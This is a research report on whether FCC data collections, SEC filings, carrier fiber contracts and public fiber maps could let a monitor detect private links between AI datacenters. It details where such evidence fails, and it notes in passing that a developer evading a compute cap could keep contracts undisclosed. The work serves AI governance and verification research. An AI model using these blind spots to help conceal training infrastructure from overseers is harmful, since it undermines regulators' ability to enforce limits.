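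Companies that failed to file risked fines of up to $160,000 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, with a ceiling of $1,575,000 for a single continuing violation. False statements could bring criminal penalties. The ceiling on fines was low for a large company. Comcast estimated that filing would cost it $1.5 million without the maps and more than $50 million with them. The FCC called Comcast's estimate of over 500,000 hours "strikingly excessive" and used 22,500 hours in its own calculation, but even at that figure the largest fine was not far from the cost of complying.

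The FCC estimated that about 4,000 companies and institutions might have to respond. Between 1,700 and 1,800 were providers, counting mobile companies, and the rest were only buyers. The FCC put the total burden at 536,000 hours, an average of 134 each, or about $33.5 million in staff time, plus $10 million for consultants, equipment and other outside costs. Providers reported almost $45 billion in revenue from these services in 2013, so if the estimates were right, the collection cost the industry about a tenth of one percent of a year's sales.

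Individual estimates varied widely around the average. BT Americas expected to spend 100 to 120 hours, while CenturyLink, a large incumbent, expected to spend 40,000. A rival group of carriers said CenturyLink's figure "hardly seems credible". Companies have a reason to exaggerate the burden of a collection they oppose, or to understate it if they want their competitors' data.

Some of the objections nonetheless describe what records the companies kept. Alaska Communications Systems said it did not record whether a connection was fiber or copper. Two cable associations said their members had no maps of the fiber running to customers, and Cincinnati Bell said it would have to search archived paper files. The FCC responded by asking for some items, such as geographic coordinates for each building, only from companies that already kept them. A regulator can order a company to create a missing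 record, but that takes longer and costs more than copying an existing one.

The FCC wanted the month and year in which competitive providers first connected each building, but it found these dates especially hard to get because companies often didn't keep them in an accessible form. It therefore planned to ask about a random sample of roughly 1,600 of an estimated 200,000 buildings, plus the four connected buildings nearest to each.

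### What the collection missed

The FCC collected data only in areas where the incumbent was under price-cap regulation. The 13 price-cap incumbents averaged more than 6 million lines each, and the 754 others averaged fewer than 8,000. The collection therefore covered areas with more than 90% of incumbents' lines. Coverage of long-distance routes was probably worse, because the excluded areas were mostly rural and a route between two cities may cross several of them. Providers could leave those stretches off their maps, so a continuous cable might appear as disconnected pieces.

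The collection was also a single snapshot, so it doesn't show change over time. The FCC had first asked for data from both 2010 and 2012, which would have shown some change, but OMB's review reduced this to 2013 alone. The fiber maps, however, had to be accurate on the date of filing, so a map filed in February 2015 could show a route that didn't exist when the company sent out the bills it filed with the map.

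The FCC's *Business Data Services in an Internet Protocol Environment* (2017), the order that concluded the proceeding, says the collection identified 491 companies that provided business data services over their own facilities. The 1,700 to 1,800 potential providers included mobile companies and others that might have nothing to report, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show how many companies failed to file.

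### Late corrections

The FCC hired Marc Rysman, an economist at Boston University, to analyze the data. *Empirics of Business Data Services* (Rysman 2016) examined revenues, locations and prices, and two other economists reviewed it. Some large cable companies corrected their filings after the study was final, more than a year past the last deadline.

DelNero (2016), who headed the FCC bureau in charge, described the cable companies' corrections as "substantial" in a letter to one of the reviewers. The companies had originally listed only the places where they were selling service or had a fiber connection. The corrections added places, in some cases whole census blocks, that they reached or could serve over networks combining fiber with coaxial cable. DelNero said the additions left most of the analysis unaffected because the study dealt mainly with competition over fiber.

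Rysman revised the study to address the corrections, and the FCC's staff reran the regressions with competition from cable included. Shetler's *Peer Review of Professor Marc Rysman's White Paper* (2016) reports that a coding error in the rerun meant nine of its 55 tables of results needed updating, though the findings stayed the same. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Releases Additional Peer Review Materials in Business Data Services* (2016) records that both reviewers then supplemented their reports.

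Some carriers disputed that the damage was small. Telecompetitor reported that AT&T, CenturyLink and four other carriers called the data "irretrievably flawed", and Benton's *ILECs* reports that they accused cable operators of understating the number of locations with competition. Next TV's *FCC Pressed to Re-Vet Business Data Study* describes a second request from incumbents to strike the study and review the new version afresh. Data showing more competition would have strengthened the incumbents' case against price regulation.

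The corrections matter little for links between sites, which don't run over coaxial cable. But they show that large companies can leave out many locations for more than a year, perhaps only because they read the instructions narrowly. The incumbents had a commercial reason to look for these omissions, while competitors might have no reason to look for a missing link between two AI datacenters.

### Who could see the data

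Companies filed much of this information on the understanding that it would stay confidential. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Protective Order* (2013) proposed to restrict the most sensitive items, including network maps and bills, to outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in a competitor's business decisions. Under the draft, the lawyers and consultants could include people working for non-commercial participants in the proceeding.

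Five parties commented on the draft, and only AT&T opposed it. Even so, AT&T supported the filing of maps, arguing that the whole effort would be less useful without them. It also objected to a confidentiality measure the FCC was considering, which would have set standard rules for aggregating results before reviewers could take them out of the secure system. AT&T argued that such rules would be impractical and could expose lawyers' confidential work. The FCC agreed and dropped the idea.

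The final protective order, from October 2014, put the most sensitive data in a "secure data enclave" run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reviewers could analyze data there but not download, print or email it, and NORC had to log what they opened. They could use the data only for the FCC's proceeding, so an economist who noticed a very large connection between two datacenters could not have used that finding in a study of AI.

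Fifty people applied for access to the data in the summer of 2015, and eight companies or groups objected, one of them on behalf of 126 clients. The datacenter operator US Signal argued that disclosure would harm it even under the protective order. Service Electric, a cable company, warned that maps of its fiber could expose it to sabotage. The FCC's *Order and Modified Data Collection Protective Order* (2015) rejected nearly all the objections, partly because the companies had raised them too late. It also noted that the freedom of information law allows the agency to withhold trade secrets but doesn't require it to.

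But the same order removed much of the data that would have interested someone looking for links between sites. Concerns about the risk to critical infrastructure had come up during OMB's review, so the FCC reduced the detail that even approved reviewers would see.

| Item | What the FCC received | What approved reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber routes | Street-level maps from competitive providers | Which providers had fiber in a census block, or how far a connected building was from fiber |
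| Customers | Names | Codes |
| Data rates | The bandwidth sold | The bandwidth up to 1 gigabit per second; above that, only that it was higher |
| Prices | Charges for each circuit | Charges for each circuit |

The FCC argued that none of this would hurt an analysis of competition. Once a carrier has laid fiber to a building, it can raise the bandwidth above 1 gigabit per second at little extra cost, so the exact rate is little evidence of its market power. The exact rate is essential for studying inter-site links, because without it a 2-gigabit office connection and a 400-gigabit wavelength between datacenters would have looked the same.

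FCC staff still had the original filings, so a government looking for such links would have started with far more information than outside reviewers had. Some participants kept pressing for more, and the 2017 order addressed a motion for additional information on the fiber maps.

### The 2017 order and present collections

The FCC used the data to support two quite different policies. In the spring of 2016, it proposed a new system for regulating markets without enough competition, whatever technology a carrier used (FCC, 2016). In April 2017, after a change of leadership, it chose much broader deregulation, with one of its three commissioners dissenting. The FCC found that even one nearby competitor could hold prices down. It conceded that there was "no ideal dataset" and said it had also relied on other evidence.

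In the order, the FCC lifted price caps on older, slower circuits to customers' premises in counties it judged competitive enough. It considered faster services generally competitive everywhere, even where no rival had facilities nearby. The dividing line was a DS3 circuit, which carries about 45 megabits per second. A 400-gigabit wavelength carries almost 9,000 times as much. The FCC kept its power to demand information, but after 2017 price regulation gave it less reason to examine individual high-capacity circuits.

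The FCC's regular broadband filings cover service to end users. Form 477, which FCC (2017) describes as a mandatory filing twice a year, covers their broadband connections. The FCC's current national broadband map shows the internet access that providers offer at homes and businesses. An investigator can use the map to learn which companies serve a neighborhood, but it doesn't show the fiber routes between cities, the dark strands in a cable or the two ends of a private circuit.

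## What contracts between carriers and AI companies disclose

Contracts between carriers and AI companies contain much of the detail that the FCC no longer collects, because a company that pays hundreds of millions of dollars for fiber wants the contract to identify that fiber. The public rarely sees these contracts, but it does see press releases, remarks on earnings calls and the accounts that listed companies must file with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

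The main case is Lumen Technologies, which was called CenturyLink at the time of the FCC's collection. Lumen assembles custom networks largely from its spare conduit and fiber and sells them under the name Private Connectivity Fabric (PCF). In October 2025, Lumen put the total value of its PCF contracts at more than $10 billion (Lumen, 2025). It reported another $2.5 billion with its results for the year, and the total reached nearly $13 billion in February 2026.

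Lumen (2026) named Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as one of the customers. Anthropic had chosen Lumen to build "a high-capacity, purpose-built network" in North America. Naming the developer is useful because AI developers often rent computing from cloud companies, in which case the fiber contract may list only the cloud company. But Lumen gave no route, endpoint, strand count or separate price for Anthropic's network.

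### What an IRU contract contains

Carriers usually sell fiber on this scale through an indefeasible right of use (IRU). An IRU typically lasts 20 years, according to Lumen's 2025 annual report to the SEC (*Form 10-K*).

A dark fiber contract normally divides the route into segments and lists the endpoints of each, along with the number of strands and the type of fiber. It includes maps, and after construction the carrier adds drawings of the cable's actual route. The customer pays most of the price in installments tied to signing and delivery, then pays an annual maintenance charge, often set per route mile.

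Before the customer accepts the fiber, the carrier tests it. Technicians send pulses of light down each strand and measure the reflections, which show where the strand has a splice, a sharp bend or a break. They also measure how much light the strand loses from end to end and compare the result with the limit in the contract. The customer then has a fixed number of days to object. Acceptance usually starts the contract term and triggers a payment.

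A signed test report would be excellent evidence for a monitor because it shows that continuous fiber connected two places on a particular date. It doesn't include a data rate, however, because technicians test the fiber with their own equipment before the customer attaches its transmitters.

| Part of the contract | What it would tell a monitor | What Lumen's February 2026 announcement and annual report give |
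|---|---|---|
| Parties | The buyer, or a company acting for it | Anthropic's name, and "hyperscalers" as a group |
| Segments and endpoints | The route, and perhaps the buildings | "North America", for Anthropic |
| Number of strands | Potential capacity | Fiber miles for the whole company |
| Term | How long the buyer controls the fiber | 20 years, as the typical term of an IRU |
| Price and payment dates | Scale and progress | Combined value and signs of large prepayments |
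| Acceptance test | Whether the fiber works, and since when | A warning that delivery and performance conditions can affect revenue |

Contracts rarely restrict what traffic a customer may send, beyond requiring that it be lawful, so even a complete, unredacted IRU would probably not show whether the customer wanted the fiber for training.

### Why the contracts stay private

Securities law exists to inform investors. A 1976 Supreme Court test defines a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The value of a large fiber contract may well be material, but the address of the datacenter it serves rarely will be, since it makes little difference to the shares' value.

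A listed company must attach some of its material contracts to its filings, but the SEC's rules mostly exempt contracts made in the ordinary course of business, which for a carrier includes selling fiber. The carrier must still file a contract if its business substantially depends on it.

The exhibit list in Lumen's annual report has 18 entries under the heading for material contracts. Lumen describes all of them as management contracts or pay plans, so none is a PCF contract. The list also includes dozens of loan and bond agreements and the 2025 agreement to sell Lumen's home fiber business to AT&T for $5.75 billion. The PCF contracts are together worth more than twice as much as that sale, and almost three times the $4.4 billion market value of outside investors' shares in Lumen in June 2025.

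A contract that becomes public may be redacted. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact terms without asking the SEC first, provided the terms are immaterial and the company treats them as confidential. Prices, strand counts and street addresses are obvious candidates. The SEC's staff can demand the full text, but their job is to protect investors rather than to look for AI datacenters. Some older IRU agreements are public, and researchers have used them to locate fiber routes.

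Accounting rules also require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though not to name the customer. Lumen reports that it had no such customer in 2025, but this doesn't show that its PCF contracts are spread over many buyers. Lumen's revenue was $12.4 billion, so the threshold was $1.24 billion a year. If a single buyer had signed all $13 billion of contracts, and Lumen spread the revenue evenly over 20 years, that buyer would account for $650 million a year, or about 5%.

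Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, has revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it can spend a billion on fiber without having to tell investors. Securities filings therefore tend to reveal more about a mid-sized carrier that depends on a few big deals than about its AI customers.

### What the accounts reveal anyway

Readers might expect to find the PCF contracts in Lumen's "remaining performance obligations", a standard disclosure of the revenue a company expects from work it has contracted to do but hasn't yet done. Lumen reported about $6.0 billion at the end of 2025 and expected to recognise only $1.6 billion of it after 2027.

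Those figures are far too small to include most of the PCF contracts. Twenty-year contracts worth more than $10 billion would bring in most of their revenue after 2027. Most are missing because the disclosure leaves out leases, and Lumen treats payments for dark fiber, which large AI companies seem to prefer, as lease revenue. An IRU for lit capacity would normally be included.

Prepayments indicate the size of Lumen's PCF business better than revenue, which badly understates it. When a customer pays in advance, Lumen records the money as deferred revenue and recognises it gradually over the term. Deferred revenue grew by $230 million in 2023, about $1.8 billion in 2024 and about $2.7 billion in 2025. Lumen attributes part of the improvement in its 2025 cash flow to advance payments for PCF. Its revenue from dark fiber and conduit rose by only $112 million that year.

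Lumen's accounts also give some evidence about the type of link. Its deferred revenue includes contract liabilities, which cover ordinary service contracts but not leases. Contract liabilities fell from $733 million to $647 million during 2025, while total deferred revenue rose by billions, so the growth most likely came from leases of dark fiber and conduit.

If that inference is right, inspecting Lumen's private files would probably reveal the route and strand count of a PCF link, but not its provisioned capacity.

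A carrier generally starts to recognise lease revenue when it hands over the fiber, so revenue can also indicate roughly when fiber was delivered, though not where. In Lumen's group of growing products, which includes dark fiber, conduit and wavelengths, lease and regulatory revenue from large enterprise customers rose from $179 million in 2023 to $256 million in 2024 and $401 million in 2025. Much of the increase probably comes from dark fiber.

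Part of the nearly $13 billion is still only promised. Lumen warns that bad weather, permits and shortages of labor or supplies could delay construction or raise its costs, and that shifts in demand could "reduce or even eliminate" future profits from PCF.

### What 41 million fiber miles could mean

Lumen had 17 million intercity fiber miles at the end of 2025. It expects 47 million by the end of 2028 and about 58 million by 2031, 41 million more than in 2025. Fiber mileage is the most specific physical figure in the February announcement, but a great many different networks could have the same mileage.

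The table shows three of them and gives the potential capacity of the added fiber at any one point on the route, based on the planning figure of 30 terabits per second per fiber pair.

| How Lumen might add 41 million fiber miles | Length | Added potential capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cables with 432 strands | About 95,000 route miles | About 6,500 terabits per second |
| Cables with 1,728 strands | About 24,000 route miles | About 26,000 terabits per second |
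| Extra strands spread evenly over the present network | 340,000 route miles, none of them new | About 1,800 terabits per second |

The third case is artificial, because the 340,000 route miles include city networks and cables in Asia, but something like it may be closest to the truth. Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer* notes that Lumen's chief financial officer sees no good business model in new long-haul routes. Lumen's annual report also describes making money from conduit it already has. Crews can pull a large new cable through existing conduit without adding a route to any map, so a monitor who looked only for new routes might miss most of Lumen's expansion.

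The potential capacity in each row far exceeds the one or two fiber pairs that could connect two sites training a trillion-parameter model. The total therefore can't rule out a link between any two cities on Lumen's network, and it doesn't show that any capacity has been provisioned.

Lumen says it calculates route miles and fiber miles by internal methods that may differ from those of other companies. Adding several carriers' totals could therefore mix incompatible figures. It could also count some strands twice, since Lumen leases a substantial part of its fiber network from other carriers.

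### Verizon and Google

On July 24, 2026, Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, told investors that Google had agreed to use Verizon's dark fiber to connect its datacenters. Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026) quotes him valuing the agreement at "well in excess of a billion dollars". Quartz (2026) reports that Verizon expects to announce more AI infrastructure deals worth several billion dollars by the end of the year.

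Verizon had already made a similar deal. Reuters' *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network to power AI* (2025) describes an agreement from the previous November to build high-capacity fiber routes between datacenters of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

The Google announcement states more clearly than Lumen's that the fiber will run between datacenters, so there is little doubt that Google is buying inter-site links. It also identifies the product as dark fiber, so Google will control the capacity. But Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google* puts Verizon's network at over 500,000 route miles, and the price doesn't show which of them Google will use.

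An analyst might try to estimate the quantity of fiber from the price. Lumen linked $2.5 billion of new contracts to the last 11 million fiber miles of its planned growth. If the money paid for exactly that fiber, the price was about $230 per fiber mile. At that price, Google's first $1 billion would buy about 4.4 million fiber miles from Verizon, or about 10,000 route miles of 432-strand cable.

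The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Strands already in the ground may cost less than new ones, the price may include maintenance or space in amplifier huts, and Lumen may keep some of its new fiber to sell to others. A billion-dollar price shows that Google wants a lot of fiber, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate even the fiber's total length.

Verizon had a commercial reason to announce the deal, since it wants investors to see it as a supplier to the AI industry. Its annual revenue is more than $130 billion, so it could probably have kept a contract of this size private. Published deals therefore overrepresent contracts that make the carrier look good and customers that don't mind being named. A developer trying to evade a cap would presumably ask the carrier not to disclose the contract.

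### Zayo and NVIDIA

Converge Digest lists Zayo as privately held by two investment firms, DigitalBridge and EQT. Zayo used to file annual reports with the SEC, but went private in 2020 when these firms bought it. A private company generally has to file such reports only if it has sold securities to the public in a registered offering or has a very large number of shareholders. It can borrow from banks and sell bonds to large institutions without having to file them, and these lenders may receive detailed accounts that the public doesn't.

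Zayo published more physical detail than Lumen. In April 2026 it announced 8,000 route miles of construction with more than 15 million fiber miles. Dividing fiber miles by route miles gives an average of about 1,900 strands per route mile. At 30 terabits per second for each pair, the potential capacity would be about 28,000 terabits per second. The average doesn't give the strand count of any particular route, but it is a much better figure than Lumen's fiber miles alone allow.

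In the April announcement, Zayo also said that six entirely new routes would make up 3,000 of the 8,000 miles. The rest are overbuilds, in which Zayo adds fiber along routes it already has. In August Zayo described the project as "more than 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber". Someone who read only that description might assume that all 8,000 miles follow new routes.

Zayo disclosed its construction plans before it named the main customer. In April, it referred only to "a leading global AI infrastructure partner", and in August it named NVIDIA as that partner. Zayo and NVIDIA could decide when to release the name, and securities law did not obviously require Zayo to release it at all.

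Even though the customer is named, it's unclear who will use the fiber. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) describes NVIDIA as an early customer of a network that Zayo will own and operate. Zayo expects smaller cloud companies, model developers, and health care and finance businesses to use it too. NVIDIA might take a large share of the strands or only a few, for its own datacenters or for those of companies that buy its chips. A single pair of strands would be about a thousandth of the fiber in an average cross-section of the project.

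Zayo also presents the network as useful for both training and inference (running finished models for users). Traffic for both can share a cable and even a strand. A company that splits a training run between two cities might sign the same contract as one that copies finished models from one city to the other. The deals with NVIDIA, Google and Anthropic are good evidence of a relationship and of roughly when it began, and the totals show that carriers are building or selling fiber on a very large scale, but none of this is evidence of a training run split between datacenters.

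### The capacity swaps of 2001

Companies can also sign contracts for capacity that nobody wants. Around 2001, carriers that had built far more fiber than they could sell began to buy capacity from one another in matched deals. Two of the best-known cases involved the Denver carrier Qwest and Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fiber network.

Suppose carrier A sells carrier B a 20-year indefeasible right of use (IRU) for $100 million and buys a different one from B for the same price. Neither company ends up with more money, but if A counts the whole sale as revenue at once and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, it reports $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of expense in the first year. Both contracts may describe real strands on real routes, and the companies may actually pay each other, even if no data ever moves over those strands.

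In 2004 the SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently recognising more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002 through several methods, including booking revenue from IRU sales and swaps immediately. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the accusations. In 2005 the SEC found that Global Crossing had not properly told investors how much its reciprocal deals contributed to the results it promoted.

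The SEC alleged that Qwest had made promises outside the main contract that let some buyers later exchange their capacity for capacity elsewhere. Where a carrier makes such a promise, even the complete text of an IRU may give the wrong route for a link.

Lumen now owns what remains of the American networks of Qwest and Global Crossing. It bought Qwest in 2011 and, in 2017, the carrier Level 3, which had bought Global Crossing. Lumen's current accounting removes the main attraction of a swap, because it spreads revenue from indefeasible rights of use (IRUs) over the contract term and does not count simultaneous exchanges of transmission capacity as revenue.

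Lumen's accounts also make it unlikely that the PCF contracts are mostly swaps. At the end of 2025, Lumen had committed to about $1.9 billion of purchases from all its vendors and about $1.9 billion of future operating lease payments. Even if all of that money went to PCF customers, it would equal less than a third of the nearly $13 billion in PCF contracts that Lumen has sold.

Companies still have legitimate reasons to hold fiber they don't use, such as protecting themselves against a future shortage. Carriers also have a reason to announce large totals. Lumen's shares rose from about $1 in July 2024 to the high single digits by February 2026, and Lumen says the PCF contracts contributed to its recovery. To tell whether a strand is in use, an inspector would need evidence from outside the contract, such as an order for transmitters or the electricity bill for an amplifier hut. The bill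 would be weaker evidence if several customers share the hut.

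## Reconstructing the United States long-haul fiber map from public documents

Carriers rarely say where their fiber runs when they announce a contract, but sources such as network maps for customers, city council papers and court rulings have revealed much of this information. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) combined enough of these sources to map long-distance fiber across the continental United States. Competitive carriers had filed street-level maps with the FCC in February 2015, but the FCC showed approved reviewers only a reduced version. *InterTubes* is therefore a good test of what outsiders can learn without a regulator's powers.

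### Four steps

The researchers counted a link as long-haul if it was at least 30 miles long, connected population centers of at least 100,000 people, or carried the fiber of at least two providers. They built the map in four steps:

1. They started with nine providers, including AT&T, Verizon, Level 3 and Zayo, whose published maps showed the actual path of the fiber. These maps gave them 267 cities and 512 conduits.
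2. They checked the paths against public records and looked for places where providers shared a route. The records included right-of-way filings, environmental impact statements, press releases and the few IRU contracts that are public.
3. They added 11 providers, among them Sprint, CenturyLink and Cox, whose maps showed which cities they connected but not the path between them. They provisionally drew each link along the closest known right of way, such as a road or railway.
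4. They went back to the public records to confirm or correct those guesses.

Many of the records were made for purposes other than mapping networks. A plan for a Florida parkway listed Comcast's cables among the utilities beside the road, and a city council update in Urbana, Illinois, included photographs of Comcast and AT&T fiber. Landowners had sued over cables along railways, and the settlement website named the companies involved. Carriers don't control most of these documents, so a carrier that publishes no detailed map can still leave evidence of its routes.

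Some of the map rests on a chain of inferences. Cox's own map showed only that it had a link between Gainesville and Ocala, Florida. A lease indicated that Cox used Level 3's fiber there, and a news article with a map indicated that Comcast did too. The researchers concluded that all three companies were in one conduit. That is plausible, but it would be wrong if Level 3 had two separate cables between those cities.

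### The Los Angeles to San Francisco route

Sprint's map showed its cities in detail but not the paths between them. To find the path from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers searched the web for the names of the two cities along with "fiber IRU", AT&T and Sprint. They found what they call an agency filing, which showed that AT&T, Sprint, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon all shared the route.

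The filing is a United States Tax Court opinion, *Anschutz Co. v. Comm'r* (Haines, 2006), on how Qwest had divided its construction costs between the conduit it sold and the conduit it kept. The opinion therefore describes the construction at length. Qwest began the route in December 1988 for AT&T, Sprint, MCI and WilTel. MCI later became part of Verizon, WilTel part of Level 3, and Qwest part of CenturyLink, so the names on the map differ from those in the opinion.

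The ruling confirms that these companies shared the route, but a line on a map doesn't show that some carriers bought conduit for only part of it. Each carrier's cable ran only through the portions it had bought. Qwest laid several conduits at once and kept some for itself. This left it with unconnected pieces of empty conduit, and it later had to lay another 153 miles as part of a project to turn them into a working line.

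Durairajan and colleagues use "conduit" for either a tube or a trench, and count fiber in adjacent pipes as shared, so their conduits are better understood as stretches of common path than as single pipes. The fact that five carriers shared the route does not mean that each had fiber from end to end, or that all their cables were in one pipe.

The same ruling contains details missing from the licensing files and press releases. In February 1996, Qwest granted WorldCom an IRU in 24 dark fibers on three routes, including Denver to El Paso, for about $65 million. Qwest kept the other fibers in the same cables. The ruling came out ten years after the deal, and only because Qwest's parent company disagreed with the tax authorities.

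### How much the providers share

The finished map has 273 cities, 542 conduits and 2,411 links. Links far outnumber conduits because the researchers counted each provider's links separately, and several can follow the same conduit. About 90% of the conduits (486) carried links from at least two of the 20 providers, and just over half carried links from at least four. The conduits between Salt Lake City and Denver, Phoenix and Tucson, and Philadelphia and New York each carried links from 19 providers.

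Sharing saves a lot of money. Qwest buried its conduit from a train with a plow that could lay several pipes at once. According to Haines, each additional pipe generally added only the cost of buying and handling the materials.

The 11 providers in the third step had 1,153 links in total but added only 30 conduits to the map. This suggests that the first nine maps had already captured most of the main routes. But the method probably exaggerates the overlap somewhat, because the researchers initially placed each new link on the closest known right of way.

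### How complete the map is

Durairajan and colleagues state that their map is incomplete. They tested it with traceroute, a program that records the routers a test packet passes through. Router names often contain hints about the city and the operator, so they could match about 4.9 million recorded paths from early 2014 to the conduits on their map.

The researchers' map had 18 providers in the conduit between Portland and Seattle. The traceroute data suggested another 13, which would mean that the map had found only 58% of the conduit's users. However, the map covered only 20 providers, so at least 11 of the 13 must have been companies that the researchers had never tried to map. The evidence for the 13 is also weaker, because a recorded path can show that a company's traffic went from one city to the other, but not that the company had fiber in that conduit. Some of the 13 may have been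 renting wavelengths from one of the 18.

In *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018) found a larger gap when they used the map to study delays. The map had no known path for 31 links, or about 6%. These long links mostly ran east to west and made up 33% of the total length, even when measured in straight lines. They probably ran through conduits already on the map, but there were too many possible combinations to tell which. So even a map that showed every conduit between two cities might not show which ones a particular link used.

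Bozkurt and colleagues also looked at each provider's links separately and found that 8 of the 20 networks were split into disconnected pieces. Either the map lacked some conduits or it didn't list every provider that used them. For instance, AT&T advertised delays between some cities that were shorter than its mapped links could allow. Comparing advertised delays with a map is an easy way to detect that fiber is missing from the map, but it doesn't show where the fiber is.

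For finding links between AI datacenters, the map's scope is a bigger limitation than any of these errors. Its 20 providers include none of the big cloud companies, and it leaves out detailed city networks, so it doesn't show which buildings a link connects. Commercial maps may not be much better. Those that Durairajan and colleagues examined typically covered five to seven national providers, and the sources of their data were unclear.

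### Why a shared conduit doesn't identify the user

Suppose a monitor suspects that a developer is splitting a training run between a datacenter near Salt Lake City and another near Denver. The map shows a suitable route with 19 providers. Any of them could have sold the developer dark fiber or a wavelength, or leased strands to another carrier that did. The developer could also have put its own cable in a neighboring pipe. But the map would look the same if the two datacenters had no link, because the 19 providers carry plenty of ordinary traffic between the two cities.

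The map doesn't help with capacity either, because it has no strand counts and doesn't show how much of the fiber is lit.

Sharing does help a monitor, because new links tend to follow the same few corridors and the map gives a government a list of companies to question. Nineteen companies is a manageable number if the government can compel them to answer. But the Portland to Seattle case suggests the real list could be much longer, and a developer with its own cable might not be on it.

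### Why internet measurements miss private links

Traceroute sends packets with a limit on how many routers they may pass through. The router where a packet reaches its limit discards it and normally returns an error message, which reveals the router's address. Traceroute raises the limit by one each time to build a list of the routers along the path.

Sending test packets from outside can't work for a private link between two datacenters, because the public internet has no route across it. The amplifiers and wavelength equipment along the fiber wouldn't reply in any case, because they handle light and don't read packet addresses. More measurements from more places would not solve either problem.

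InterTubes found SoftLayer, a hosting company that was not among its 20 mapped providers, in 30 conduits, compared with 21 for Verizon. Traceroute detected SoftLayer because its network carried public traffic. If SoftLayer had also run a private link on other strands of the same cable, traceroute would not have detected it.

Even public traffic is hard to match to a particular conduit. Bozkurt and colleagues had unusually good access, through a content delivery network with servers near both ends of about half the conduits. Only 11% of all conduits had a round-trip time within 25% of what their length predicted. For example, the conduit between Salt Lake City and Phoenix is 944 km long, so a round trip should take about 9.3 milliseconds. The fastest one took 15.1 milliseconds, enough for light to go out and back over about 1,540 km of fiber. The researchers couldn't establish what route such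 data had taken.

One likely reason is that carriers often send traffic through tunnels, which hide the routers in between. *A hop away from everywhere* (2023), a study of intercontinental links, reports the same limitation, since it could not identify the physical infrastructure underneath the links it measured.

### Newer maps and a 2026 audit

*iGDB* (Anderson, Salamatian and colleagues, 2022) is a database that covers much more of the world than InterTubes and that users can update automatically. To map its 8,323 land paths, the researchers used published sources to identify which places were connected, then drew the shortest road route between them. Nobody surveyed the actual paths. Most InterTubes routes have an iGDB path within 25 miles, but the Houston to Atlanta route does not, most likely because it follows a gas pipeline instead of a road.

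So iGDB is better evidence that a carrier connects two cities than of where the cable runs. Anderson and colleagues also say that they can't validate the combined database, because there is no authoritative source to compare it with. In one of their examples, a traceroute from Kansas City to Atlanta showed routers in Dallas and Houston. They inferred that the data also passed through a router in either Tulsa or Oklahoma City, which a tunnel had hidden from the traceroute.

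They report that fewer providers now publish exact maps, and that many consider the paths of their cables a security risk. This makes the first step of the InterTubes method harder to repeat. Researchers in Australia had the same problem in *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026). They had no data on exactly where fibers and conduits ran, so they assumed that cables follow major roads and railways. They couldn't find a map for TPG, which has the second-largest market share, and grouped it with Vocus, which had bought its fiber.

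Sahoo and Acharya (2026) reach a similar view of the public evidence in *Disjoint in Name Only*, a more recent audit of how often a customer's main and backup connections, which look separate on the internet, depend on the same buildings or cables. They write that complete data on physical paths "remain unavailable outside the carriers", and that reconstructed maps inherit the errors of the steps used to make them. They therefore looked for indirect signs of sharing instead of drawing another map.

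Network operators list the buildings where they connect to other networks in a public registry. Pairs of operators from the same region had about four times as much overlap in their listed buildings as pairs from different regions. But two operators sharing a building doesn't show that a given circuit of either one passes through it.

Simultaneous route withdrawals also failed as a sign that two networks depend on the same cable. In none of the 12 cases that Sahoo and Acharya examined did both networks withdraw internet routes in the same minute when the cable broke, while randomly shifted data produced a match 44% of the time. Because coincidences can be very common, a search for AI links that correlates public signals needs the same kind of control.

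Sahoo and Acharya say the registry is less informative for long routes on land, so they propose estimating fiber length there from the travel time of test packets. They haven't tried this yet, and they point out that two separate routes can be equally long. The test packets also would not reach a private link. They advise customers to ask carriers to attest to the physical path wherever public data suggest a problem.

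### What happened when carriers compared their own maps

Carriers once combined their internal records to trace particular circuits. When network engineers discussed InterTubes in 2015, one complained that the industry treats almost all fiber maps as proprietary. In *Academic Paper*, a post to their mailing list, Donelan (2015) recommended an older study by the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body that had access to the carriers' own maps and staff.

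The study grew out of the September 11 attacks. Some financial firms had paid for backup lines on separate routes, then found that carriers had since moved some of the lines without telling them. The Federal Reserve Board's *National Diversity Assurance Initiative* explains the concern that a long telecommunications failure could halt the country's wholesale financial system. In 2004 the Federal Reserve, ATIS and seven large carriers set out to trace the main and backup circuits of ten banks.

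ATIS (2006) reports that the 20 circuits consisted of 68 segments. The main carrier had bought some stretches from other carriers, which had sometimes bought them from others. The companies had no shared circuit numbers, so people had to match the segments by hand. One carrier needed 24 staff members and four computer systems, and some had to scan paper maps. The work took about 2,500 hours and cost about $209,000, or roughly $10,000 per circuit, even though the team mapped only one of the ten pairs from end to end. NANOG's *Final report* (2006) reports that the Federal Reserve's Malphrus concluded that checking for separate routes is daunting.

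The smaller carriers didn't know that their segments belonged to a critical Federal Reserve circuit. A carrier in the middle of an AI developer's link could likewise be unaware of the link, and could truthfully tell an inspector so. The Federal Reserve also had no way to verify what the carriers told it about its circuits.

The results could also go out of date quickly. Four of the pairs had been on separate routes from the start and still were, but ATIS found that two of them had stayed separate only by luck, because the records contained no instruction to leave them in place. Rechecking later would have meant repeating about 80% of the work.

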